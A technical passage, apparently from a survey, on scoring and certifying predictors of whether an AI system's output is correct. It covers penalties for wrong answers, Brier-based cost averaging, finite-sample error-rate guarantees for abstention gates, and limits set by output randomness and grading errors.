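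Most benchmarks use t = 0, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how this affects comparisons. On 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. Any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

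The study also gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same questions and stated the scoring in each. It described the scoring as credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. All four models abstained more often as t rose. At a penalty of 1, their average scores were between 0.14 and 0.46, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This is clear evidence of overconfidence at those thresholds, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't rank their answers, because a model with a good ranking also scores below zero if it abstains too rarely.

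The study then tested a simple remedy. The model answered twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the question did not mention scoring, this lowered accuracy for every model, from 0.71 to 0.61 in the case of Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated the scoring, the remedy raised the score of every model at every penalty tested. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

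### The Brier score and log loss as averages over costs

An evaluator often doesn't know L, or expects it to vary between users. The Brier score already averages over all values of L. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain this using regret, the extra cost of a gate compared with a perfect one that accepts every success and rejects every failure. If we measure costs in units of L, an accepted failure adds t to the regret and a rejected success adds 1 − t.

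Consider a success with prediction p. A gate that follows Chow's rule wrongly rejects it at every threshold above p, so twice its total regret over all thresholds is

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)².

The gate wrongly accepts a failure with prediction p at every threshold up to p, which gives

∫ 2t dt from 0 to p = p².

These are the squared errors in the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore twice the average regret when every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and it is also the area under the Brier curve. (The main theorem in Flores and colleagues omits the factor of two, although the proof in their appendix includes it. Rankings are unaffected.)

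Log loss is a similar average in which each threshold has weight 1/[t(1 − t)], so the integrals become −ln p for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure. A threshold of 0.99 gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 0.5, and values of L − 1 between 10 and 100 get the same total weight as values between 1 and 10. Log loss therefore suits users for whom some errors are hundreds of times worse than others.

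The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that AUROC is also an average of regret if the predictions are calibrated. But the thresholds in this average are the predictor's own predictions. If most predictions are near 0.9, AUROC mainly reflects decisions in which a failure costs about ten times as much as a rejection, even if no user has such costs. Flores and colleagues repeat Hand's objection that a model trained to estimate outcomes shouldn't determine how much each kind of error matters.

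### The objection that many cost ratios are implausible

Since the Brier score spreads its weight evenly over t, half of it falls on values of L below 2 and only a tenth on values above 10. For a hospital that considers a wrong answer at least ten times as bad as a manual check, 90% of the weight falls on irrelevant values of L. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that the Brier score gives weight to values of L that no clinician would consider.

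Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which about 20% of patients had the disease and plausible treatment thresholds ranged from 5% to 20%. The disease is the positive class. Higher net benefit and lower Brier scores are better.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score restricted to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
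| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Treating no one has a much better ordinary Brier score than using the highly sensitive test, but it is the worse choice at both treatment thresholds shown.

The last column shows the reply of Flores and colleagues, which is to keep the Brier score but average only over plausible thresholds. Let l and u be the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, and let clip(z) move any value below l up to l and any value above u down to u. The bounded Brier score is

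{mean of [v − clip(a(x))]² − mean of [v − clip(v)]²} / (u − l).

It is twice the average regret between l and u, and equals the ordinary Brier score when l is 0 and u is 1. In the simulation, it ranked the tests in almost the same order as net benefit at 5% did. The main exception was treating everyone, which does well at 5% and badly at 20%.

In the simulation, a test labelled "well calibrated" had a worse ordinary Brier score (0.17) than one labelled "underestimating risk" (0.15). That should be impossible if the two tests differ only in calibration, so at least one label is probably wrong. The mathematical reply to Assel and colleagues doesn't depend on this example.

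For the ten inputs, suppose L is between 4 and 10, so that t is between 0.75 and 0.90. The predictor's bounded score is 0.165, compared with 0.21 for a predictor that always gives 0.6, so it removes 21% of the regret over this range. Its ordinary skill score is 0.32. The four predictions from 0.10 to 0.50 could all have been 0.70 without changing the bounded score, because the gate would still reject those inputs at every threshold in this range. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a good result is not evidence of calibration outside the range.

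Flores and colleagues also applied the score to a real disagreement about treatment. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk, but recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers trained two models with XGBoost and adjusted one for a threshold of 2%. The adjusted model had a much worse Brier score (0.0415 compared with 0.0263), but its bounded score between 1.66% and 3% was 18% better. Restricting the range of thresholds can therefore reverse a choice between models, though this is one example, and the winning model had been adjusted for a threshold within that range.

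### What published papers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the papers with binary classifiers and list their metrics.

| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUROC | Below 25% | Below 25% | 78.8% |
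| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers with binary classifiers. Accuracy here is the share of yes-or-no decisions that are right. It measures cost correctly only if both kinds of error are equally bad, which for a gate means L = 2.

Repeating the classification with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same overall pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers. Their labels matched the model's for accuracy and both areas, but they found precision and recall harder to classify. The large differences between fields are probably real, though small ones might not be. The survey covers all kinds of classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about how researchers evaluate success predictors.

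### What a user must know to apply each tool

The tools differ mainly in how much they require a user to know about costs.

| Tool | What the user must know |
|---|---|
| Total cost or net benefit at one threshold | L |
| Decision curve or Brier curve | Nothing to draw it, but L to read it |
| Bounded Brier score | The lowest and highest plausible L |
| Brier score or log loss | Nothing, if the built-in weighting of costs is acceptable |

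Flores and colleagues argue that people who can't name an exact cost ratio can often rule out extreme ones. An operator might be sure that a wrong output is worse than five manual checks but not worse than fifty, which puts the threshold between 0.80 and 0.98. A probability distribution over L would be more precise, but few operators could justify one.

All these tools assume that the gate can decide on each input separately. If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of inputs a day, the gate must accept the other K inputs, whatever L is. The total cost is then L × (K − TP) + (n − K), and a predictor can change only TP, the number of accepted successes. The predictor that puts the most successes among its top K therefore has the lowest total cost at every value of L, whether or not it is calibrated. Flores and colleagues consider AUROC a suitable summary for an operator whose K varies or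 isn't known in advance.

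## Finite-sample guarantees on the error rate of accepted outputs

A threshold that met an error tolerance on past data may miss it on new inputs, even ones of the same kind. As with PredictaBoard's coverage figures, chance can make a gate's selective risk (its error rate among accepted inputs) look lower than it is, and picking the best of many thresholds makes this more likely. Statistical methods can account for both problems, but they require more data or accepting fewer inputs.

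### Certification without any observed failures

The simplest case is a threshold fixed in advance and a sample in which every accepted output was right. If the true error rate were r, the chance that n accepted outputs were all right would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To certify an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that this chance is at most 5% when r is 5%. That takes 59 accepted outputs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

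| Error rate to certify | Accepted cases needed, no failures | Accepted cases needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Only accepted inputs count toward the sample size, so a gate that accepts a fifth of its inputs needs about 1,500 marked inputs to certify an error rate below 1%, and about 15,000 to certify one below 0.1%.

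PredictaBoard's strictest results fall well short of this standard. The pair with 5.1% coverage at a 5% tolerance accepted about 110 questions and made at most five errors on them. Even if the threshold was fixed in advance, five errors in 110 show only that the error rate is below 9.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Choosing a threshold from the data

An operator who wants to choose among many thresholds can keep the guarantee by following a fixed procedure:

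1. Set aside calibration data, which are marked inputs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Fix the tolerance, the confidence level and the candidate thresholds before looking at the outcomes.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the selective risk at each threshold.
4. Test the thresholds from strictest to loosest. A threshold passes if its bound is within the tolerance.
5. Stop at the first one that doesn't pass, and use the last one that did. If none passed, reject everything.

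*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) brought this method, called fixed sequence testing, to the calibration of machine learning models. Call a threshold bad if its true selective risk is above the tolerance. The procedure can't certify any bad threshold unless it certifies the first one in the sequence, and at 90% confidence that happens at most 10% of the time. This holds even if selective risk goes up and down along the sequence.

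Without a fixed order, the operator would have to divide the allowed chance of a false certification among all the thresholds. With 200 thresholds and 95% confidence overall, certifying a 5% error rate would take 162 accepted cases without a failure instead of 59.

Fixed sequence testing can stop at the first threshold it tries, because the strictest threshold may accept too few cases to pass even if none of them fail. The operator should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough cases to make passing possible, and can use the predictions but not the outcomes to choose it.

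### The first guarantees for deep networks

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced this kind of guarantee for deep image classifiers. Its method runs a binary search over thresholds, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 calibration images, and divides the guarantee's allowed probability of failure among the steps. Because each step depends on the errors seen in earlier ones, this division does not ensure the guarantee in general, though it does if selective risk rises steadily as the threshold falls.

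On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they reported a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% confidence, while accepting almost 60% of the images. An error meant that the right label was not among the classifier's top five. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was wrong 6.5% of the time without the gate. With a tolerance of 1%, the gate accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those.

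The published CIFAR-10 bounds look too low for 99.9% confidence. At the 1% tolerance, the reported rates imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. With those counts, the method's formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the published 0.99%. The test error stayed within tolerance at all six tolerance levels tried, but that is much weaker evidence than a guarantee at 99.9% confidence.

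### Four confidence bounds

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared three ways to calculate the bound. The simplest is Hoeffding's. If R is the observed error rate among n accepted cases, and δ is the allowed chance of error, the bound is

R + √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)].

With 1,000 accepted cases, an observed error rate of 2% and 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the upper bound on the true error rate is 0.02 + √(3.00/2,000), or 5.9%. Kotte's formula uses the two-sided constant, ln(2/δ) ≈ 3.00. The one-sided constant, ln(1/δ), would give 5.4%.

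Hoeffding's bound uses the same margin whatever the error rate. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the outcomes, s², which is small when nearly every output is right:

R + √[2s² ln(2/δ) / n] + 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)].

In the example, s² is 0.02 × 0.98, and the bound is 3.8%.

The third method imagines a series of bets that the error rate is below the tolerance a. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. A bet of size κ multiplies this wealth by 1 + κa after a success and by 1 − κ(1 − a) after a failure. If the true error rate is a or higher, the wealth does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. Reaching 10 therefore certifies the tolerance at 90% confidence. With a tolerance of 4% and a constant bet of 0.5, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and each failure by 0.52. After 980 successes and 20 failures it is about 560,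 far more than enough. At a tolerance of 3% it would be only 3.7. (Kotte's version adjusts the bets to the errors seen so far.)

When outcomes are simply right or wrong, one can also use the exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is at least δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this bound.

| Bound at 90% confidence | 20 failures in 1,000 | 20 failures in 100 |
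|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 5.9% | 32% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.8% | 37% |
| Betting, constant bet of 0.5 | 3.2% | 29% |
| Exact binomial | 2.7% | 26% |

The last term of the Bernstein bound makes it worse than Hoeffding's on small samples with many errors. The exact bound is best in both columns, so it is the natural choice for a success predictor with yes-or-no outcomes. The other three also work when an output can be partly right, as in some of Kotte's tasks.

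### Guarantees on expected error

The guarantees so far hold with high probability. At 90% confidence, at most one calibration set in ten leads to a threshold whose selective risk exceeds the tolerance. Other guarantees bound only the expected error, averaged over all possible calibration sets. Suppose half of these sets lead to a selective risk of 6% and the other half to 14%, at the same coverage. The average of 10% meets a tolerance of 10%, but half of all operators would exceed that tolerance. Most operators calibrate a gate once and then rely on it, so the high-probability guarantee is usually closer to what they need.

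*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard method for controlling expected error. The method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration data, then picks the loosest threshold that keeps the average loss within the tolerance. The proof assumes that the loss on each input never rises as the gate becomes stricter. Generalized risk, which counts accepted failures as a share of all inputs, meets this condition.

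Selective risk can rise when a stricter gate rejects successes, as it did on the ten inputs. Rewriting it as an average doesn't fix this. Suppose an accepted failure scores 1 − a, an accepted success −a and a rejected input 0. Selective risk is then within the tolerance a exactly when the mean score is at most zero, but rejecting a success still raises its score from −a to 0.

Without the condition, the method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. The 2022 paper suggests replacing each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold. For selective risk, accepted successes would then no longer offset accepted failures, so the gate would reject everything.

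### LEC and its missing condition

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, first released in December 2025, use the rewritten score with a simple rule. A threshold is acceptable if

a × (cases accepted) − (failures accepted) ≥ 1,

and the method picks the loosest such threshold. At a tolerance of 5%, 20 accepted cases without a failure are enough, compared with 59 for the high-probability guarantee at 95% confidence.

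In tests on trivia questions with a tolerance of 5%, LEC accepted 71.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 62.4% with the Clopper-Pearson bound, while Hoeffding's bound gave no usable threshold. LEC's average error rate over 500 random splits of the data stayed within the tolerance, but often only just. For one model on commonsense questions it was 4.97%, so individual splits must often have exceeded 5%.

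The method also works with two models, with the second receiving the inputs the first is unsure about. At an error tolerance of 5%, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of the commonsense questions, and adding Llama 3.1 8B raised this to 33.9%. The two thresholds had to be chosen together, since calibrating each model separately did not keep the combined error rate within the tolerance. This is probably because the second model receives only the questions the first passes on.

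However, the proof uses a step from conformal risk control that requires the condition selective risk doesn't meet, and the guarantee can't hold in general. Suppose the predictions are random numbers, the system fails on 20% of inputs, and the tolerance is 10%. The ten highest-ranked calibration cases are all successes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. LEC then accepts some inputs, and 20% of the accepted outputs are wrong, because random predictions can't separate failures from successes. Any rule that ever accepts an input in this situation has the same problem. A high-probability guarantee avoids it by allowing for a small share of misleading calibration sets.

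### Corrections for selective risk

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows how to correct the method. The correction depends on how much the risk changes when one calibration case is left out. If the predictions rank inputs reasonably well, leaving out one case seldom moves the threshold far, so a small reduction in the tolerance is enough.

With 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% for the uncorrected gate and slightly above for the corrected one. Learn then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee, was well above 90% but accepted fewer images. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and there is no proof yet that the estimate is always large enough. It also applies to the rewritten score, so it must be divided by coverage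 to convert it into an error rate among accepted inputs, a step the published corollary omits. At 60% coverage, 0.006 becomes 0.01.

Guarantees that don't use the ranking are much looser. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that the expected excess over the tolerance is of order √(ln k / n) for k thresholds and n calibration cases. A similar result by Angelopoulos allows an excess of almost 8 percentage points with 200 thresholds and 1,000 cases.

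In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (August 2026), Lin and Dong accept a weaker guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. Their method requires the rewritten score to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, so it can't select a threshold that passes by chance while stricter ones fail. They tested two language models on conversational and medical questions at a tolerance of 15%, with 100 random splits each.

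| Method | Splits that exceeded the tolerance | Inputs accepted, Llama 3.1 8B on conversational questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest threshold within the tolerance on past data | 61–72% | 55.8% |
| LEC | 18–27% | 45.8% |
| Lin and Dong | 7–14% | 42.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound | 1–3% | 35.4% |

The ranking of the methods is plausible, but the numbers are doubtful. Lin and Dong's rule, as published, would reject everything at this tolerance unless at least six answers tied for the highest score, so the experiments must have used a different rule. The results are also inconsistent. With 1,500 calibration cases on the conversational questions, the reported error rates average 14.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That implies that about a third of the splits should exceed 15%, but the paper reports 12%.

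### The abstention floor

Any gate can keep its error rate low by rejecting nearly everything, so operators also need to know how much they will have to reject. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) guarantees selective risk and the acceptance rate together. A simple formula also gives the minimum share of outputs they must reject, before any calibration.

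Let m be the system's error rate on all inputs and a the tolerance. The system's accuracy is 1 − m, so coverage can't exceed (1 − m) / (1 − a), the same limit as in PredictaBoard. The gate must reject the rest:

share rejected ≥ 1 − (1 − m) / (1 − a) = (m − a) / (1 − a).

For the ten inputs, m is 0.4. At a tolerance of 10%, any gate must reject at least 0.3/0.9, or one third, of the inputs, which rounds up to four of the ten. A gate using the predictor in the table has to reject seven.

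A good predictor needs to reject far less than a share 1 − a/m of inputs (75% here), because it rejects mostly failures. That formula gives the share of failures, not of all inputs, that one would have to remove if no successes were lost and the number of accepted inputs stayed the same.

At a given tolerance, only a more accurate AI system can lower the floor. On a task of finding names in news articles, Kotte measured error rates of 42% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 24% for one with 72 billion. At a tolerance of 10%, the floor is 35.6% for the smaller model and 15.6% for the larger one. Better predictions can bring a gate closer to the floor but can't lower it.

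### How often certification succeeds

Kotte's study, published in June, is the broadest test of these methods on language models. It tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets covering name extraction, data extraction into a fixed format, question answering and multiple choice. It used up to six confidence scores as predictions, most of them based on the model's output. With tolerances of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, this gave 716 configurations. About 60% of each dataset was used for calibration and the rest for testing. Although the title refers to conformal risk control, the guarantees are high-probability ones, at 90% confidence.

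| Bound | Configurations certified | Certified but above tolerance on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 0 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 0 |

Over five random splits, only one certified configuration exceeded its tolerance, far fewer than the permitted 10%. This suggests that the bounds were too conservative. A binomial bound certified more configurations, and 6 of its 479 certificates failed on test data.

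Most of the certified configurations were easy ones. Of the 80 that the betting method certified, 72 were among the 88 configurations with little variation in their errors. The fixed-format extraction task had an average error rate of 3%, while the rates on the other seven datasets averaged between 33% and 80%. Even at a tolerance of 40%, the best bound certified only 28% of the configurations for name extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice.

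Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to the floor, but a floor of 30% or 40% doesn't rule out a certificate for the remaining inputs. Weak predictions partly explain the low numbers, since many of the scores had AUROCs near 0.5. The testing procedure probably contributed too, because it started at the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 cases. At a tolerance of 10%, Hoeffding's bound can't pass with fewer than 150 accepted cases, even with no errors. The Bernstein bound needs 71 and the betting method 49. A good gate could therefore fail at the first step, so the study probably underestimates how many configurations could be certified.

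### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Kotte tested 16 transfers of a threshold from one dataset to another, either from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, or from trivia to questions typed into Google. With a tolerance of 10%, the error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers, and in the other two the threshold rejected almost all outputs.

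The new datasets were much harder, with overall error rates between 40% and 84%. To meet the tolerance, a gate would have had to reject at least a third of the inputs on the easiest dataset and at least 82% on the hardest. For four of the models, which account for 11 of the 16 transfers, the study lists no valid certificate at this tolerance on the original datasets. The result is therefore clear evidence that thresholds don't carry over to harder data, but weaker evidence about certified thresholds.

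A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome also failed on 14 of the 16 transfers. This is little evidence about adaptive methods in general, because the published update rule lowers the threshold after a failure and raises it after a success, the reverse of what it should do. As expected with such a rule, the gate ended up accepting nearly everything or rejecting nearly everything in most runs.

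Another method stayed within the tolerance on all 16 transfers. It received the correct outcome for every input, including the rejected ones, and accepted outputs only while the evidence supported doing so. On easier data it accepted between 65% and 97% of inputs. Such complete feedback takes a lot of work, since someone has to check even the outputs that the gate rejects. But Kotte proves that a gate that receives only the outcomes of accepted outputs can't guarantee its error rate under arbitrary changes, unless it accepts nothing. Such a gate can detect a change in the inputs only by accepting some outputs, and by then its error rate may have exceeded the tolerance.

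### An average over similar inputs

Even if nothing changes, a certificate covers only the average over accepted inputs, and only the failures that the grading detects. If a gate has a certified error rate of 5%, the outputs it accepts could be wrong on 1% of common questions and 41% of a rarer kind that makes up a tenth of accepted inputs. The certificate does not protect a user who asks mostly the rarer kind, and it does not show that any particular output is safe.

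An operator can certify each kind of input separately, but this takes much more data. To certify an error rate below 1% for each of ten kinds, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates are right, the operator needs 528 accepted cases of each kind with no failures.

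## Limits set by random outputs and grading errors

Even a success predictor with complete information about an AI system before a run can get a mediocre score, because the system may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and the grader may grade an answer incorrectly. Repeating the run averages out the system's randomness, but a faulty answer key gives the same wrong grade every time.

### The best possible score when outputs are random

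Let q be the system's expected accuracy on an input, which is the probability that a random run succeeds. By the earlier formula, predicting q gives an expected squared error of q(1 − q), and no other prediction made before the run has a lower one. The lowest expected Brier score is therefore the mean of q(1 − q) over the inputs. Inputs with q = 0.5 add the most to this minimum, and inputs that the system always or never gets right add nothing.

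Suppose q is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.5 for the rest. The Brier floor is (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. Always predicting the base rate of 0.7 scores 0.21, so a predictor that outputs the exact q for every input has a skill of only 0.19.

Its AUROC is limited too. With 100 inputs of each kind and one run per input, the system would typically get 90 successes and 10 failures on the easier kind, and 50 of each on the harder kind. Of the 8,400 success-failure pairs, the predictor ranks 4,500 correctly, ranks 500 incorrectly and ties on 3,400, which gives an AUROC of 0.74.

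The highest possible skill score is the variance of q, the system's chance of success on each input, divided by b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Here it is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. A low skill score can therefore mean that the system's chance of success varies little between inputs, rather than that the predictor is bad.

Randomness also limits coverage. For a system with accuracy p and an error tolerance of t, the maximum coverage is p/(1 − t), which is 78% when accuracy is 70% and the tolerance is 10%. This assumes a perfect ranking of the outcomes, which nobody can know in advance. A gate that acts before the run can accept only the easier half of these inputs at that tolerance, and none at a tolerance of 5%. A verifier doesn't face these limits because it checks the finished output.

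Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' outcomes varied between runs even at temperature zero, where random sampling is turned off. They attribute this to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changing server load. Their measure of outcome consistency is the mean of (2q − 1)², with q estimated from five runs. Since (2q − 1)² equals 1 − 4q(1 − q), a consistency of C implies a Brier floor of (1 − C)/4. A consistency of 0.6 therefore implies a floor of 0.10, or 0.125 after correcting for the small number of runs.

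### Expected accuracy or a single outcome as the target

Yang and colleagues propose scoring predictions against the model's expected accuracy on each question, which they estimate by running the model many times. They call this "capability calibration" and the usual comparison with whether a single output is correct "response calibration". On trivia questions, they found that a single wrong answer from Olmo-3-7B was weak evidence of its ability, because its expected accuracy on the questions it got wrong covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

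Their main theorem connects the two scores:

mean of (a(x) − q)² = expected Brier score − mean of q(1 − q).

The subtracted term is the variance of correctness over the model's random outputs, the same quantity as the floor above. Because this variance doesn't depend on the predictions, both scores have the same ideal prediction for predictors that use only the input, and they rank those predictors in the same order on average. Scoring against single outcomes only makes the ranking noisier.

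The study's simulations support this reading. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of predicting success for three open models on seven datasets. In 15 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, scoring against single outcomes always led to the same choice of method as scoring against expected accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b, the chance of a different choice was 12.3% on one set of mathematics problems, 6.0% on another, and below 5% on the other five datasets.

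Expected accuracy matters more when a system gets several attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Yang and colleagues predicted this chance from the result of one run (0 or 1) and, separately, from a probe trained on expected accuracy. The table shows the mean squared error of both predictions for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 90 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest.

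| Prediction based on | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome, MATH-500 | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Probe, MATH-500 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| One outcome, AIME | 0.052 | 0.099 | 0.231 | 0.417 |
| Probe, AIME | 0.058 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.299 |

After one failure, the first method predicts that the model will never succeed. The probe does much better on MATH-500, but its errors are also large on AIME. On hard problems, a small error in q, the chance of success on one attempt, greatly changes the predicted chance of success over many attempts. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 47% if q is 0.01 and 96% if q is 0.05.

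If we use one outcome as the prediction of expected accuracy q, the average squared error is q(1 − q), so the study's figures for one attempt also estimate the Brier floor. We can use these figures and each model's accuracy to calculate the highest possible skill on MATH-500 and how far a constant prediction would be from expected accuracy. The last three columns are mean squared differences from expected accuracy.

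| Model | Accuracy | Brier floor | Highest skill | Constant | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 90.1% | 0.035 | 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 0.054 | 0.62 | 0.087 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.7% | 0.024 | 0.41 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

For Qwen3-8B, the probe's skill would be about 0.28 when scored against single outcomes and 0.46 when scored against expected accuracy. More than half of the probe's ordinary Brier score would come from randomness in the model's outputs.

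The study's baseline was a predictor that outputs random numbers, which is easy to beat. Stated confidence does not beat a harder baseline, a constant prediction, for Olmo and Qwen. Neither method clearly beats the constant prediction for gpt-oss-20b, although both could rank the questions to some extent. The floors come from one run per question, so the small differences for gpt-oss-20b could be due to chance.

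### Dividing a budget of attempts

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the predictions help decide how many attempts each question should get. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability q, the probability that the first success comes on attempt k + 1 is q(1 − q)^k. The best plan is to give each new attempt to the question for which this probability is highest.

Take two questions with q = 0.9 and q = 0.3. The first attempt goes to the easier question. A second attempt there would add only 0.09, so the harder question gets the next four, which add 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10. The easier question then gets its second attempt. (The plan assumes that someone can recognize a right answer among several wrong ones.)

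In all six tests, with three models on MATH-500 and AIME, plans that allocated attempts based on measured expected accuracy solved the most problems. Plans based on single outcomes did worse and are impractical, since finding out the outcome uses up an attempt. Plans based on probes or stated confidence often did better than dividing attempts equally.

### When a single outcome is the right target

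When someone must decide whether to accept a single finished output, only the correctness of that output matters. Comparing a verifier's prediction with the model's expected accuracy would wrongly penalize the verifier for recognizing that a usually successful model has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues also recommend response calibration for judging a single answer.

A gate that decides before the run is a different case. Its operator will see only one outcome for each accepted input, but q is still the best available prediction. Averaging several runs of each accepted input estimates the same selective risk with less noise.

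### How many runs each input needs

With k runs, the standard error of an estimated q is √[q(1 − q)/k]. For q = 0.5, that is 0.16 with 10 runs and 0.05 with 100. Yang and colleagues used 100 runs per question. To check this choice, they drew smaller samples from 200 runs. Both the Brier scores and the ranking of methods were stable at 100 runs for most combinations of model and dataset, and often with fewer.

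Using the observed success rate q̂ to estimate q makes the score too high by q(1 − q)/k on average. Subtracting q̂(1 − q̂)/(k − 1) for each input removes this bias. The correction is the same for every predictor, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Training needs fewer runs. Probes trained on ten answers per question did about as well as probes trained on a hundred.

If an evaluator has plenty of unused inputs, running each new input once gives a more precise average score than repeating old ones. Repeated runs are more useful when the benchmark is small or when the evaluator wants to estimate the floor. Two runs per input are enough for a rough estimate. They disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the estimated floor is half the share of inputs on which they disagree.

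Expected accuracy also depends on the model's settings. When Yang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, average accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point on three datasets. The ranking of questions by expected accuracy stayed very similar on trivia but changed more on grade-school mathematics, where most questions were easy.

### Random grading errors

Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader gets 5% of the grades wrong at random. On average, the grader passes 855 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and fails 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Nearly a third of the recorded failures are therefore right answers. A predictor that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has a measured AUROC of only 0.84. A gate that accepts exactly the 900 right answers has an apparent error rate of 5%, although its true error rate is zero.

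Let s be the share of recorded successes that are real and f the share of recorded failures that are real. If the grading errors have nothing to do with the predictions, the measured AUROC is

½ + (s + f − 1) × (true AUROC − ½).

This is a shorter form of an equation in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main text describes AUROC as unbiased in this case, but the equation shows that it moves towards 0.5. The predictors keep the same order on average as long as s + f is above 1.

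*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler formula that would give the perfect predictor a score of 0.95 instead of 0.84, but its derivation assumes equal numbers of successes and failures. The perfect predictor's score drops much more when failures are rare, as the next table shows.

| True accuracy | AUROC with 1% of grades flipped | AUROC with 5% of grades flipped |
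|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.58 |

A benchmark with a few bad labels may therefore work well for testing predictors of a weak system's success but be nearly useless for a strong system. Bad labels could partly explain a fall in AUROC from one generation of models to the next.

Random errors also make it harder to tell predictors apart. In the example with 90% accuracy, they shrink every difference in AUROC by a third, so detecting a given true difference takes roughly twice as many inputs.

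### Errors that the grader and the predictor share

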